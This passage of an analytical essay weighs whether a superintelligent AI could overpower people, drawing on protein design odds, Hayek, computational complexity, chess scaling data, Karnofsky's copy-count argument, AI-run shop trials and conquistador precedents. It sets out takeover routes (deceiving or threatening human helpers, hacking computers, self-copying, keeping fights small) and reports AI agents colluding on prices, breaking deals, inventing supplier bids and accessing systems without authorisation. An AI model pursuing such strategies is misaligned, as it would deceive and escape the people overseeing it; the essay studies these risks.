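Nick Bostrom's takeover scenario depends on a technology that doesn't exist. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines an AI system working out how to get from today's biotechnology to factories that place atoms exactly where it wants them, then secretly building enormous numbers of tiny weapons. Yudkowsky's story ends in much the same way. People solve the aliens' version of protein folding, design machines in simulation and order proteins from laboratories. An unsuspecting alien mixes the vials that arrive in the post, and the proteins assemble into simple machines that build better ones, with every step working at the first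 attempt.

Lee doubts that such technology is physically possible, and expects it would take years of trial and error if it is. The protein results allow a rough comparison between the two views. Suppose a machine has ten protein parts, each of which has to bind correctly to its neighbour. If each part had the 35.1% success rate that Claude Mythos Preview achieved at its best, the chance that all ten would work first time would be 0.351¹⁰, or about 1 in 35,000. For a 50% chance that all ten work, each part would need a success rate of about 93%.

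If the designer can test the parts separately, 12 designs for each part, or 120 in all, give about a 95% chance of getting at least one working version of every part. A designer who can do a little testing is therefore much more likely to succeed than one who has to rely on a single order.

The comparison probably makes the designer's task look easier than it is, because making a protein that binds to something is much simpler than making one that builds a machine, and nobody has decades of data on protein-built factories. On the other hand, success rates have been rising, and Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might find designs that tolerate errors. Lee's estimate of "years" is also only a guess. But a plan that needs no testing would require far greater reliability than AI systems have shown even in designing proteins that bind.

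A rogue system could avoid this problem by getting laboratories to run the tests. Laboratory staff would then see a series of strange orders instead of one, and would have more chances to ask what the orders were for.

### The dispute over the viral enzymes

Sometimes scientists have already collected the data needed for a discovery, but nobody has noticed what the data contain. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new biological system by searching existing databases of DNA from places such as soil and the ocean. Claude was looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's scientists gave it five examples to start from, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

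Over 21 hours, about 950 copies of Claude gathered more than 200,000 candidate genes, narrowed them to about 3,500 and picked 20 for closer study. One copy noticed a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA beside an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, so the system might also be useful for editing genes.

The first check of the idea also used old data, from an experiment published in 2022 that recorded the RNA in bacteria infected by one of these viruses. The researchers who published it hadn't studied this system. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the repeated DNA had produced many small RNA molecules. Anthropic's scientists then put the DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and found such molecules again. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.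 People carried out all the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had analysed the same 2022 data about a year earlier and had published none of this. But they had used Claude regularly for the past three years, and had given it a draft of Mestre's dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes. Another researcher in the field, Seth Shipman, confirmed that many of his colleagues already knew of Mestre's work.

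Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's work. Mestre told CNN he couldn't show that it had. He thinks a more likely explanation is that people with prior knowledge guided the search to a greater extent than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

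The pattern was already in public databases, so finding it took no new measurement, whoever deserves the credit. If Anthropic's account is accurate, 21 hours of searching found something that had taken an expert far longer to find. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the search was so quick partly because somebody knew where to look. Either way, the data didn't show what the enzymes do, which is the next question. Gustavo Sudre, of King's College London, told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Yuval Elani, of Imperial College London, added that robots are still far from doing the fiddly, one-off experiments that a good student does almost by instinct.

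### Can AI collect what a planner can't?

Mestre's unpublished results were dispersed knowledge until he typed them into Claude. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners fail because they can't gather and use such knowledge. A shipping agent knows which boat is leaving half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. Many of these facts would never reach a ministry, and the millions it did collect would be out of date by the time it had them.

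Markets can make use of facts scattered among many people without anyone collecting them. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, perhaps because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, and people who use tin start to economise without needing to know why it became scarcer.

Cass Sunstein, of Harvard Law School, argues against the view, now held by some, that AI could do the planner's job. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises his working paper. Some predictions, such as the result of a coin toss, need nearly perfect measurements of too many variables. Others involve people who influence one another. Whether two strangers fall in love might depend on their childhoods and on that morning's weather. Sunstein also cites the disappointing results of the Fragile Families Challenge. Following a later essay by Hayek, from 1964,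 he argues that it is impossible to explain or predict in detail what a sufficiently complex system will do.

Sunstein concedes that AI can sometimes forecast better than people, and that it might give accurate probability ranges even for complex systems. He also accepts that a system knowing "everything about everything" might predict any of them. But he objects that nobody can collect that much data, and that for some questions better AI will not usefully narrow the range.

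This is a good argument against planning an economy, but a weaker one against a superintelligence with narrower aims. A planner has to know roughly what everybody needs, whereas an agent that wants to corner one market or disable one power grid can ignore nearly all of that and read prices like any other trader.

A more direct reply is that AI systems already have access to knowledge that no ministry ever had. Hayek's planner had to ask people for information, and they had little reason to answer carefully. Users volunteer information to an AI system because they want help with their work. Mestre's group, for example, gave Claude drafts, analyses and administrative details over about three years. A system that did this for thousands of laboratories and companies could combine facts that their owners would never have shared with one another, and it would receive them while they were still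 current.

The enzyme dispute also shows what could stop this. A company that promises not to train its models on conversations can't combine those conversations in that way without breaking its promise. Users can also leave. Mestre has begun to wind down his projects with Claude, though nobody has shown that Anthropic misused his data, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before entering unpublished results. People might also lie. A factory manager who knew that an AI system was allocating steel would have the same reason to exaggerate the factory's needs as managers had under Soviet planning.

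Even willing users can type only what they can put into words. A mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail without being able to describe the sound. A microphone might capture that knowledge better than conversation could, but somebody would have to install it. Lee also doubts, in Understanding AI, that armies and weapons manufacturers would share what they know with a rogue AI system. They would probably guard the facts most useful to it, although it might steal some.

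### Facts that don't exist yet

Lee's questions about Taiwan include two kinds of unknown. The number of Taiwanese soldiers on a particular beach is already a fact, and China might learn it from a satellite or a spy. Whether the American public would support intervention is partly a fact about the future. Surveillance can't fully reveal it, because many Americans have never thought about the question, and their answer could depend on how the war began, who died first and what the president said that evening.

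Businesses have the same problem. A company can look up how many umbrellas it sold last year, but not what people would pay for a product they have never seen, because most of them will decide only when somebody offers it to them. Markets help produce this information by making people decide. An AI system with access to every database would still have to put the product on sale, or ask people to imagine it and hope that they predicted their own behaviour correctly.

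Whether a new protein will bind to its target is an intermediate case. Nobody has observed the answer, but the laws of physics already determine it, at least as a probability, so better calculation can replace some experiments. Calculation is less able to replace observation for a voter's future opinion, which depends on events that haven't happened. An agent can estimate that opinion from similar cases, wait for it to form or try to influence it. If the agent has to commit before people make up their minds, it can't wait, and a failed attempt at influence may warn the people it was trying to persuade.

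## Does more computing power keep paying off on hard problems?

An agent that replaces experiments with calculation needs computing power, which is scarce too. For some problems, the computing power required grows very fast as the problem gets larger. Several writers therefore think even a superintelligence could do little better than people on those problems.

### Why a few more cities take so much work

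In the travelling-salesman problem, a salesman has to visit each of *n* cities once and return home by the shortest route. There are

(*n* − 1)! / 2

possible round trips, where (*n* − 1)! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to *n* − 1. The formula divides by two because a trip has the same length in either direction. With 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips.

A computer that checked a billion trips a second would need almost two years to check every possible round trip through 20 cities. It would need 39 years for 21 cities and about ten million years for 25. If a superintelligence had a computer a million times faster, it could handle only 24 cities in two years.

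Computer scientists call this problem NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that always solves such a problem exactly without the work growing faster than any fixed power of *n*, and most experts think none exists.

The writer Ramez Naam used problems like this to argue that AI systems won't rapidly improve themselves. If the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, then by Naam's calculation an AI system twice as intelligent as its builders could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, since √2 is about 70% of 2. Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the system could reach 100% just by copying itself. A more sensible version of Naam's claim is that each step up in intelligence takes more work than the one before. That would slow an AI system down, but it needn't stop one that can get more computers.

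Branwen also reconstructs the general argument before attacking it. According to this argument, most tasks that matter are as hard as the travelling-salesman problem, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. Solving slightly larger cases brings slightly larger rewards, which never add up to much. Its conclusion is that a superintelligence would change very little.

### How programs avoid checking every route

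Branwen's main reply is that the theory describes exact answers to the worst cases, which people rarely need. Even an exact answer can be found without checking every route. One method builds routes one city at a time. For each set of cities visited and each city the path could end in, it keeps only the shortest path, because a longer path through the same cities to the same place can't be part of the best trip. For *n* cities, this takes roughly *n*² × 2ⁿ steps. With 20 cities, that is about 420 million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in less than a second.

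Each extra city still more than doubles the work. Better programs calculate a lower limit on the length of the routes in a large group, and discard the whole group if they already have a route shorter than that limit. People have used such methods to find the shortest route through 85,900 cities.

Approximate answers are possible for even larger problems. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. They could calculate this margin without knowing the best route by proving that no route could be shorter than a certain length. On a 1,000 km delivery round, 0.0474% is 474 metres.

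So a problem's theoretical difficulty is a poor guide to whether an agent can find good answers. But a superintelligence would also have very little to gain on the world tour, because it could shorten that route by at most 0.0474%.

An agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. Warehouse owners put barcodes on the floor so that robots don't have to recognise their surroundings. Naam cited protein folding as a problem that can be exponentially hard. But AlphaFold now predicts many protein shapes from patterns in known ones, without simulating every movement of the atoms.

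Cryptographers choose problems that are hard in typical cases as well as the worst ones. If an attacker has to guess a secret key, each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so 20 extra bits offset a millionfold increase in computer speed. Branwen answers that spies seldom need to break the mathematics. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that America's National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, tapped cables and stole keys. An AI system might find similar ways in, but some require people or machines in the right place, which computing power alone doesn't provide.

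Branwen's other objection is that a small advantage on a task can bring a large reward. Suppose a shipping company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million. If better routes cut its costs by 1.5%, its profit rises by almost half, from $3 million to about $4.5 million. Similarly, a runner can win a race by a fraction of a second. Branwen also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not the ability to solve every hard problem.

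### Chess as a model of diminishing returns

Branwen concludes that we can infer little from complexity theory about what AI systems could achieve, and that anyone who wants to set a limit has to measure how performance depends on computing power. Chess has decades of such measurements.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist, used them in a January 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. For over 30 years, computers and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially, but the best programs' Elo ratings had risen in almost a straight line. Felten asked what would happen if designing AI systems worked the same way. Suppose a machine of intelligence *I* improves itself at a rate proportional to log *I*. After a time *T*, its intelligence will have grown roughly in proportion to

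*T* log *T*,

which is barely faster than a straight line. In an exponential explosion, the rate would be proportional to *I* itself. If two machines both start at 2 and at first gain one unit a year, after 20 years the exponential one will be at about 44,000 and Felten's at about 99.

Felten thinks it very plausible that designing machines is like chess in this way, though he says we can't be sure. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, adds evidence from Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each, computing power grew exponentially while results improved linearly at best.

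Readers objected that a line can be straight on one scale and curved on another. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that an exponential version of the Elo scale would make the same predictions and would show chess programs improving exponentially. He preferred ordinary Elo because chess officials had chosen it and spaced their classes of players evenly along it. One reader replied that any such scale is arbitrary because games only show which player is better.

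In a contest, the scale used to measure skill doesn't matter. If each doubling of computing power adds 70 Elo points, a program with twice its opponent's computing power can expect to score 60%, one with ten times as much 79%, and one with a thousand times as much 98%. A constant gain in Elo per doubling is therefore enough to make a large advantage in computing power decisive, provided the opponent can't buy more computers too.

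Felten also expected progress in chess to stop soon, because no program can play better than perfectly. If a program makes a mistake in only half its games, it should score at least 25% against a perfect player, so its rating can be at most about 200 points lower. He cited research that estimated the rating of perfect play at around 3600. Stockfish's estimated rating has since passed that figure, so either perfect play would rate higher than 3600 or the two ratings aren't comparable.

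### How many points does a doubling add?

Whether more computing power keeps helping depends on the program, how much computing power it already has and the length of the game. The figures below are converted from published results.

| What was measured | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|
| Leading chess programs, 1957–2019 | 73 |
| A rule for Stockfish, from 2023 | 99 |
| Stockfish, 10-second games, unbalanced openings | 61 |
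| Stockfish, 60-second games, unbalanced openings | 39 |
| Stockfish, 10-second games, more even openings | 41 |
| Stockfish, 60-second games, more even openings | 21 |
| A new program, from 100 to 1,000 searches per move | 141 |
| The same program, from 1,000 to 10,000 searches | 57 |
| The same program, from 10,000 to 100,000 searches | 41 |

The historical figure, from Neil Thompson and colleagues' *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), probably overstates the effect of computing power, because algorithms were improving over the same years. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) used the Stockfish rule to estimate how fast the program's software had improved.

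The other Stockfish figures come from *Useful data*, a page of the project's test results. Stockfish 17 played the older Stockfish 14, which got between one and eight times as much time. In the 10-second games with unbalanced openings, Stockfish 14 trailed by 165 points with equal time and led by 18 with eight times as much, a gain of 183 points over three doublings.

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) reports on a new chess program that learned by playing against itself for two and a half days on eight graphics chips. Its rating was 2456 with 100 searches per move and 3251 with 100,000. The deeper searches examined several positions at once, which saves time but slightly weakens play, so their ratings may be a little low.

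Returns clearly diminish, but draws make them seem to diminish more than they do. In the longest games with more even openings, when Stockfish 14 had eight times as much time, 92% of game pairs (two games from the same opening with colours swapped) ended level. The Stockfish project therefore also uses a scale that compares only pairs won with pairs lost. On that scale, doubling the time adds 64 to 67 points in the shorter games and 52 to 57 in the longer ones, whichever openings the players use. Extra time still helps one side outplay the other, but fewer of the improvements change the result.

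Better software can also substitute for faster computers. In the 60-second games, Stockfish 14 would need about 16 times as much time to equal Stockfish 17, so three generations of improvements to the program helped about as much as four doublings of computing time. A superintelligence could presumably design better algorithms than people do, but it would still need computing power to test them, as Stockfish's developers do by having the program play enormous numbers of games.

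### Is human intelligence already close to its limit?

In March 2026, François Chollet, who had argued in 2017 that circumstances hold geniuses back, gave another reason to expect diminishing returns. In posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter, Noahpinion, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller, since there is little left to improve once the ball is nearly round.

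When a prize is hidden in one of eight boxes, for example, even a superintelligence can't find it more efficiently than by halving the possibilities with each question. Asking about one box at a time is already 69% as efficient.

Chollet admits that clever people fall somewhat short of the bound, and that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can mostly get the same benefits from notebooks, computers and other tools.

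Smith accepts that people may be near the limit in some kinds of thinking. He suspects, for example, that AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at recommending a film. He thinks AI would still be important, because how much a mind achieves depends on more than its efficiency. If a person extracts 90% of what a set of facts could teach, a perfect reasoner learns only 11% more from them. A system no more efficient than the person could learn far more by studying a thousand times as many facts, unless most of them were redundant.

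Tools are also limited by how quickly their users can consult them. Branwen imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to use them. It might come to understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and no such ant will ever exist. Groups of people are similarly limited because they share knowledge slowly.

Smith therefore thinks AI might discover what he calls "cloud laws", regularities that involve too many details for a person to grasp or explain. His best example is language, where researchers spent decades looking for simple rules before language models learned to write fluently without them. He suggests that economies or hot plasmas might have similar regularities, but that is speculation. If those systems are chaotic rather than just complex, a larger memory would help much less.

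Neither writer has measured how close people are to the bound. Chollet's claim could be true of puzzles with a few clues but not of problems whose solution depends on millions of weak clues.

### Paying a language model to think longer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so users can apply more computing power to a difficult question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) confirms that this helps with harder problems, but warns that people use one name for several methods. A system can extend a single line of reasoning, make many complete attempts and vote on or check the answers, or explore partial solutions and develop the promising ones. These methods require different resources and fail in different ways.

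Extending one line of reasoning can eventually reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models on 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens. At 500 tokens, the models solved 28% and 25% of the problems. Each additional 500 tokens brought a smaller gain, and accuracy fell beyond 12,000 tokens.

Repeated attempts work well when a program can check the answers. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one is right, and 44 give 99%. When there is no way to check the answers, choosing the most common one doesn't help if the attempts tend to make the same mistakes.

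*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy on easier mathematics tests levelled off before 10¹⁶ calculations per question, while accuracy on harder ones kept rising well beyond that. A chip that did 10¹⁵ calculations a second and rented for $3 an hour would do 10¹⁶ in ten seconds, for just under one cent. Over much of the range, accuracy rose by about the same amount each time computing power grew by a given factor. If every tenfold increase adds the same number of points, the next three increases would raise the cost per question to about 8 cents, 83 cents and then $8.30. Even $8.30 is a small amount to spend on a question that helps design a medicine, but it is far too much for a service that answers a billion casual questions a day.

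Using a larger model also brings diminishing returns. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five related models tasks such as adding up a list of numbers. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list. This fits a constant risk of a mistake per number, about 4% for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest. Ignoring lucky guesses, the smallest model would have about a 15% chance of correctly adding 50 numbers, and the largest about an 87% chance.

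Doubling a model's size let it handle lists about 1.6 times as long, so a model would have to be about 2.7 times as large to handle lists twice as long. Laber and colleagues found little sign that larger models needed fewer tokens, so users would pay more per token without using fewer of them.

These computing demands are real, but they grow much more slowly than the number of routes in the travelling-salesman problem. The models in these experiments were also far smaller than today's leading systems, for which returns may fade at different points. And a model that can write and run a short program doesn't need to add the numbers in words.

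### Better scores and better results

A higher test score is only useful if it helps somebody achieve something. In a simple model, Felten (Freedom to Tinker, 2018) assumes that nearly all the value of improving at a task comes within one interval of performance. Software that mishears every third word is useless for dictating letters. Software that mishears one word in a hundred is very useful, and reducing that to one in ten thousand makes it hardly more useful. Steady progress on a test could therefore produce no benefit for years, then a great deal, then almost no further benefit. Felten recognises that the model is too simple, since a better solution to one task can make others possible.

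Small improvements in ability can also have disproportionately large consequences. Branwen compares animals by their number of neurons. A cat has about 11 times as many as a mouse, but doesn't seem 11 times as intelligent. People have about 113 times as many as a cat, and psychologists keep finding precursors of human behaviour in other animals. Judged by behaviour, extra neurons seem to add little, yet people went to the Moon and drove other species extinct. Accumulated culture explains part of this, as Barak and Edelman would point out, so the comparison doesn't show what extra neurons achieve by themselves.

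Smith notes that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, while employment has barely changed and productivity growth has been good but not amazing. He quotes two explanations. Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance for the limited economic effect, while Clifford Sosin thinks reasoning mainly fills the gaps between known facts and can't produce new ones. If Teslo is right, removing the bottlenecks should bring large gains even from today's models. But if Sosin is right, the gains will come mostly in fields such as coding and mathematics, and other fields will have to wait for new facts.

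## Could an AI system with few resources gain enough to overpower people?

People also face bottlenecks, lack information, run short of money and time, and can't forecast next month's weather. An AI system that tried to overpower them would therefore only have to do better than they do. It wouldn't have to come near the best possible performance in strategy, science or anything else.

A gambling example shows how much a small relative advantage can be worth. One player has 10 chips and another has 990, and they bet one chip at a time until somebody has all 1,000. In a fair game, the poorer player has a 1% chance of winning everything. If the poorer player has a slight edge, let *r* be the chance of losing a bet divided by the chance of winning it. The chance of winning everything is then

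(1 − *r*^*a*) / (1 − *r*^*n*),

where *a* is the poorer player's starting chips divided by the stake, and *n* is all 1,000 chips divided by the stake.

| Poorer player's chance of winning each bet | Chance of winning everything, one-chip bets | Chance of winning everything, ten-chip bets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 51% | 33% | 4% |
| 55% | 87% | 18% |
| 60% | 98% | 33% |

A player who starts with ten chips and wins 55% of one-chip bets will probably ruin an opponent who starts with 99 times as much. If each bet is ten chips, the player will probably lose, because losing the first bet would end the game. In a real conflict, people who recognised the danger early could similarly try to raise the stakes by forcing a confrontation while the AI system was still weak. The system would do better to keep each dispute too small to be worth a fight.

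### Opponents with AI of their own

Barak and Edelman accept that a single AI system may one day far outperform everybody alive today across many fields. But they point out that its opponents would be the people of that time, who would have AI tools of their own.

Most of those tools would be what Barak and Edelman call short-term AI, which produces work that somebody can judge on its merits, such as a program or a bridge design. Long-term AI would make plans that span years and involve many people, as a takeover would require. To compare the two, Barak and Edelman imagine competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other consisting entirely of AI.

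The advisers in the first firm have to explain how each recommendation would improve something measurable, as when a company sells a product at a loss to gain market share. The AI chief executive in the second firm can choose a strategy that nobody could explain briefly and that works only if the firm sticks to it for years. Barak and Edelman expect this freedom to help little because they think nobody can predict far enough ahead to use it. They argue that people would lose control only if powerful AI systems with long-term goals were so much better in several important fields that anyone using only AI with short-term goals would fall far behind.

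They add that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Physicists took centuries to arrive at quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it. So people might be able to follow and use a plan they could never have invented. Developers may also be able to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system, which would give its opponents some of its abilities.

However, the human chief executive might become superfluous, as people who worked with chess engines seem to have done, an example Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with an engine could consistently beat an engine playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after engines became much stronger, presumably because the person no longer added anything. A human chief executive would also slow the firm down if every decision had to wait for approval.

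AI Impacts agrees that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but doubts that people with short-term AI could compete with a superintelligence. Even when the details are unpredictable, working out which rules of thumb to use can be difficult. People are also bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. AI Impacts concludes that the difference in skill may be smaller than expected, but that Barak and Edelman haven't shown it is close to zero. That seems right, and even a small difference could decide the outcome, as in the gambling example.

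The argument also depends on people's AI tools not turning against them. Barak and Edelman think short-term systems can't have the goal of taking over the world, because developers train them on one task at a time. They admit that such training could accidentally produce a system with long-term goals, but they expect preventing this to be easier than giving a long-term system the right goals.

### Would rival AI systems keep one another in check?

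Lee forecasts many competing AI systems because he thinks knowledge is scarcer than computing power. If computing power were scarcer, he writes in Understanding AI, the smartest system could earn huge profits, buy more chips and become smarter still, until it was far ahead of every rival. He expects the best AI for designing rockets to belong to a rocket company or one of its partners, and the best AI for designing chips to a chip company. He also expects some established firms to fail, as Kodak and Blockbuster did, but many to adapt, with power still spread across an economy not too different from today's.

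This account of who will own the knowledge is plausible, but it is less reassuring if companies get their AI from the same supplier. A rocket company and a chip company might both rent the same general model and add their own data. Their systems would then have different expertise but might share the same faults or goals.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raises a related objection in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He accepts that a balance of power between companies and governments would protect people against many dangerous technologies. But he thinks it would fail if AI systems had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate with one another. The outcome would then depend on how many AI systems there were, and what resources they had, compared with people.

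A test described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives some early evidence about such cooperation. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each managed a simulated vending machine on the same street for a year, and could email one another under pseudonyms. They soon started coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals, invented bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

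So AI agents can agree to act against their customers' interests, but they may not keep the agreement. This may be weak evidence about a takeover, because the test's designers had told each model to make more money than the others. Copies of one model with a common goal would have less reason to break an agreement.

### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky's main argument doesn't need a superintelligence at all. He assumes that developers build an AI system that can do whatever a person can do at a computer. Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computers that trained the system could then run it for

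10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 317 million years. That is enough to run 317 million copies for a year each. The world has about five billion people of working age, so the copies would equal about 6% of them. They would also outnumber the American armed forces by more than a hundred to one. If they earned money and rented more computers, Karnofsky thinks, they could soon number in the billions.

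The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. Karnofsky takes his framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra, whose central estimate of that power is ten times higher than his. Changing only that estimate would reduce the total to about 32 million copies, though he says that using all of Cotra's central estimates would raise the total, because she also expects training to take more calculations. AI Impacts lists estimates of the human brain's computing power that range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ calculations a second. In an informal poll, most experts put the figure for simulating a brain between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. At 10¹⁸, there would be only about 32,000 copies. However, an AI system might match a person's work without simulating a brain, so it could need far less computing power than these figures.

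A system acting against its owners' wishes would not start with control of all those computers. Cold Takes describes several ways in which it might gain resources:

- It could earn money, for example by trading in financial markets or inventing things for other people to sell.
- It could recruit human allies by promising them rewards, deceiving them or threatening them. The allies could own property and rent computers for it.
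- It could copy itself onto any computers it obtained, and the copies could earn more money.
- It could break into computers and use them without permission.

These methods would support one another, but none is certain to work. For example, AI systems have been more persuasive than experts in typed conversation, but nobody has tested whether they could persuade many people to help with something harmful.

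OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. Barak and Edelman suggest that people could make such access much harder by using AI to write far more software that comes with a mathematical proof of its security. They see a practical advantage in this defence because it would also stop human criminals.

Karnofsky's assumptions imply that copies would be cheap to run. A chip like the one in the previous section, which does 10¹⁵ calculations a second for $3 an hour, could run ten copies at 30 cents an hour each. Almost any skilled person can earn more than that, so a system with the same abilities should be able to pay for its own growth until it runs out of customers or chips.

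### Can AI agents run a business at a profit?

Several companies have tested how well AI systems earn money. In June 2025, Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the model failed to take up a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Employees also persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their cost, according to The Decoder, and the shop lost money.

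The second phase went better. It used newer models, gave the agent software for keeping track of customers, and added shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But most customers were still the company's own staff, and the agent could still be manipulated and made legal mistakes. In a separate trial at a newspaper's offices, two AI agents, one serving as chief executive, ran a kiosk with $1,000 in starting money. Futurism says they ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

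Andon Labs, which helped with Project Vend, also runs a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the table in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best AI system therefore earned about a quarter of what a skilled person should, but the human figure is calculated rather than taken from actual play.

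Real shops have been harder for AI systems to run. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna, with a $100,000 budget and three human employees. After four months it had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent, at $7,500 a month, accounts for about half of that loss. Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. One employee told reporters that she had to "boss the boss" and that Luna forgets things.

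Luna also lost track of its own attendance policy. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that a worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

AI-run businesses have had mixed results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a promising first two weeks at a Stockholm café with an AI manager, though curiosity may have brought in many of the customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think of their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. Eight of the businesses listed had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142, but others may have done better.

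These agents fall well short of the worker Karnofsky imagines, who could earn a skilled person's wage without supervision. They failed mostly because they forgot things, gave in too easily and waited for instructions, not because customers or markets were unpredictable. Better models and software have already reduced some of these faults in Project Vend. Small shops also make poor use of a program's strengths, whereas customers already pay Anthropic and OpenAI a great deal for AI systems that write software. But that money goes to the companies. An agent working for itself would have to find customers, hide where the money went and stay out of trouble for months without anyone reminding it of its rules.

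### How small forces conquered large states

A system that couldn't earn much might still gain control of other people's resources. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives three historical examples of small forces that did this.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him, lost the city to a revolt, then returned with a much larger army and captured it in 1521.

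Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He also captured the emperor, at a meeting he had promised would be peaceful. The Spanish then ruled through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but failed to retake the capital. Spain had complete control of the region by 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque aimed to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, and he had largely succeeded by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

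Kokotajlo argues that technology alone can't explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons and trained them to use them. He thinks the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, perhaps because they had practised elsewhere. The Portuguese, for example, had been capturing African ports for over a century. Yet Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he arrived, and the invaders also fought one another. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. If these cases are a good guide, neither missing information nor competition between AI systems would reliably protect people.

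Other writers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease caused much of the Spaniards' success. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived when the Incas were suffering both a plague and a civil war. Losing many people and leaders can weaken a state out of proportion to the number of deaths, because armies stop receiving orders and officials stop collecting taxes. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. His overall view had not changed when he later spoke about the subject in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*.

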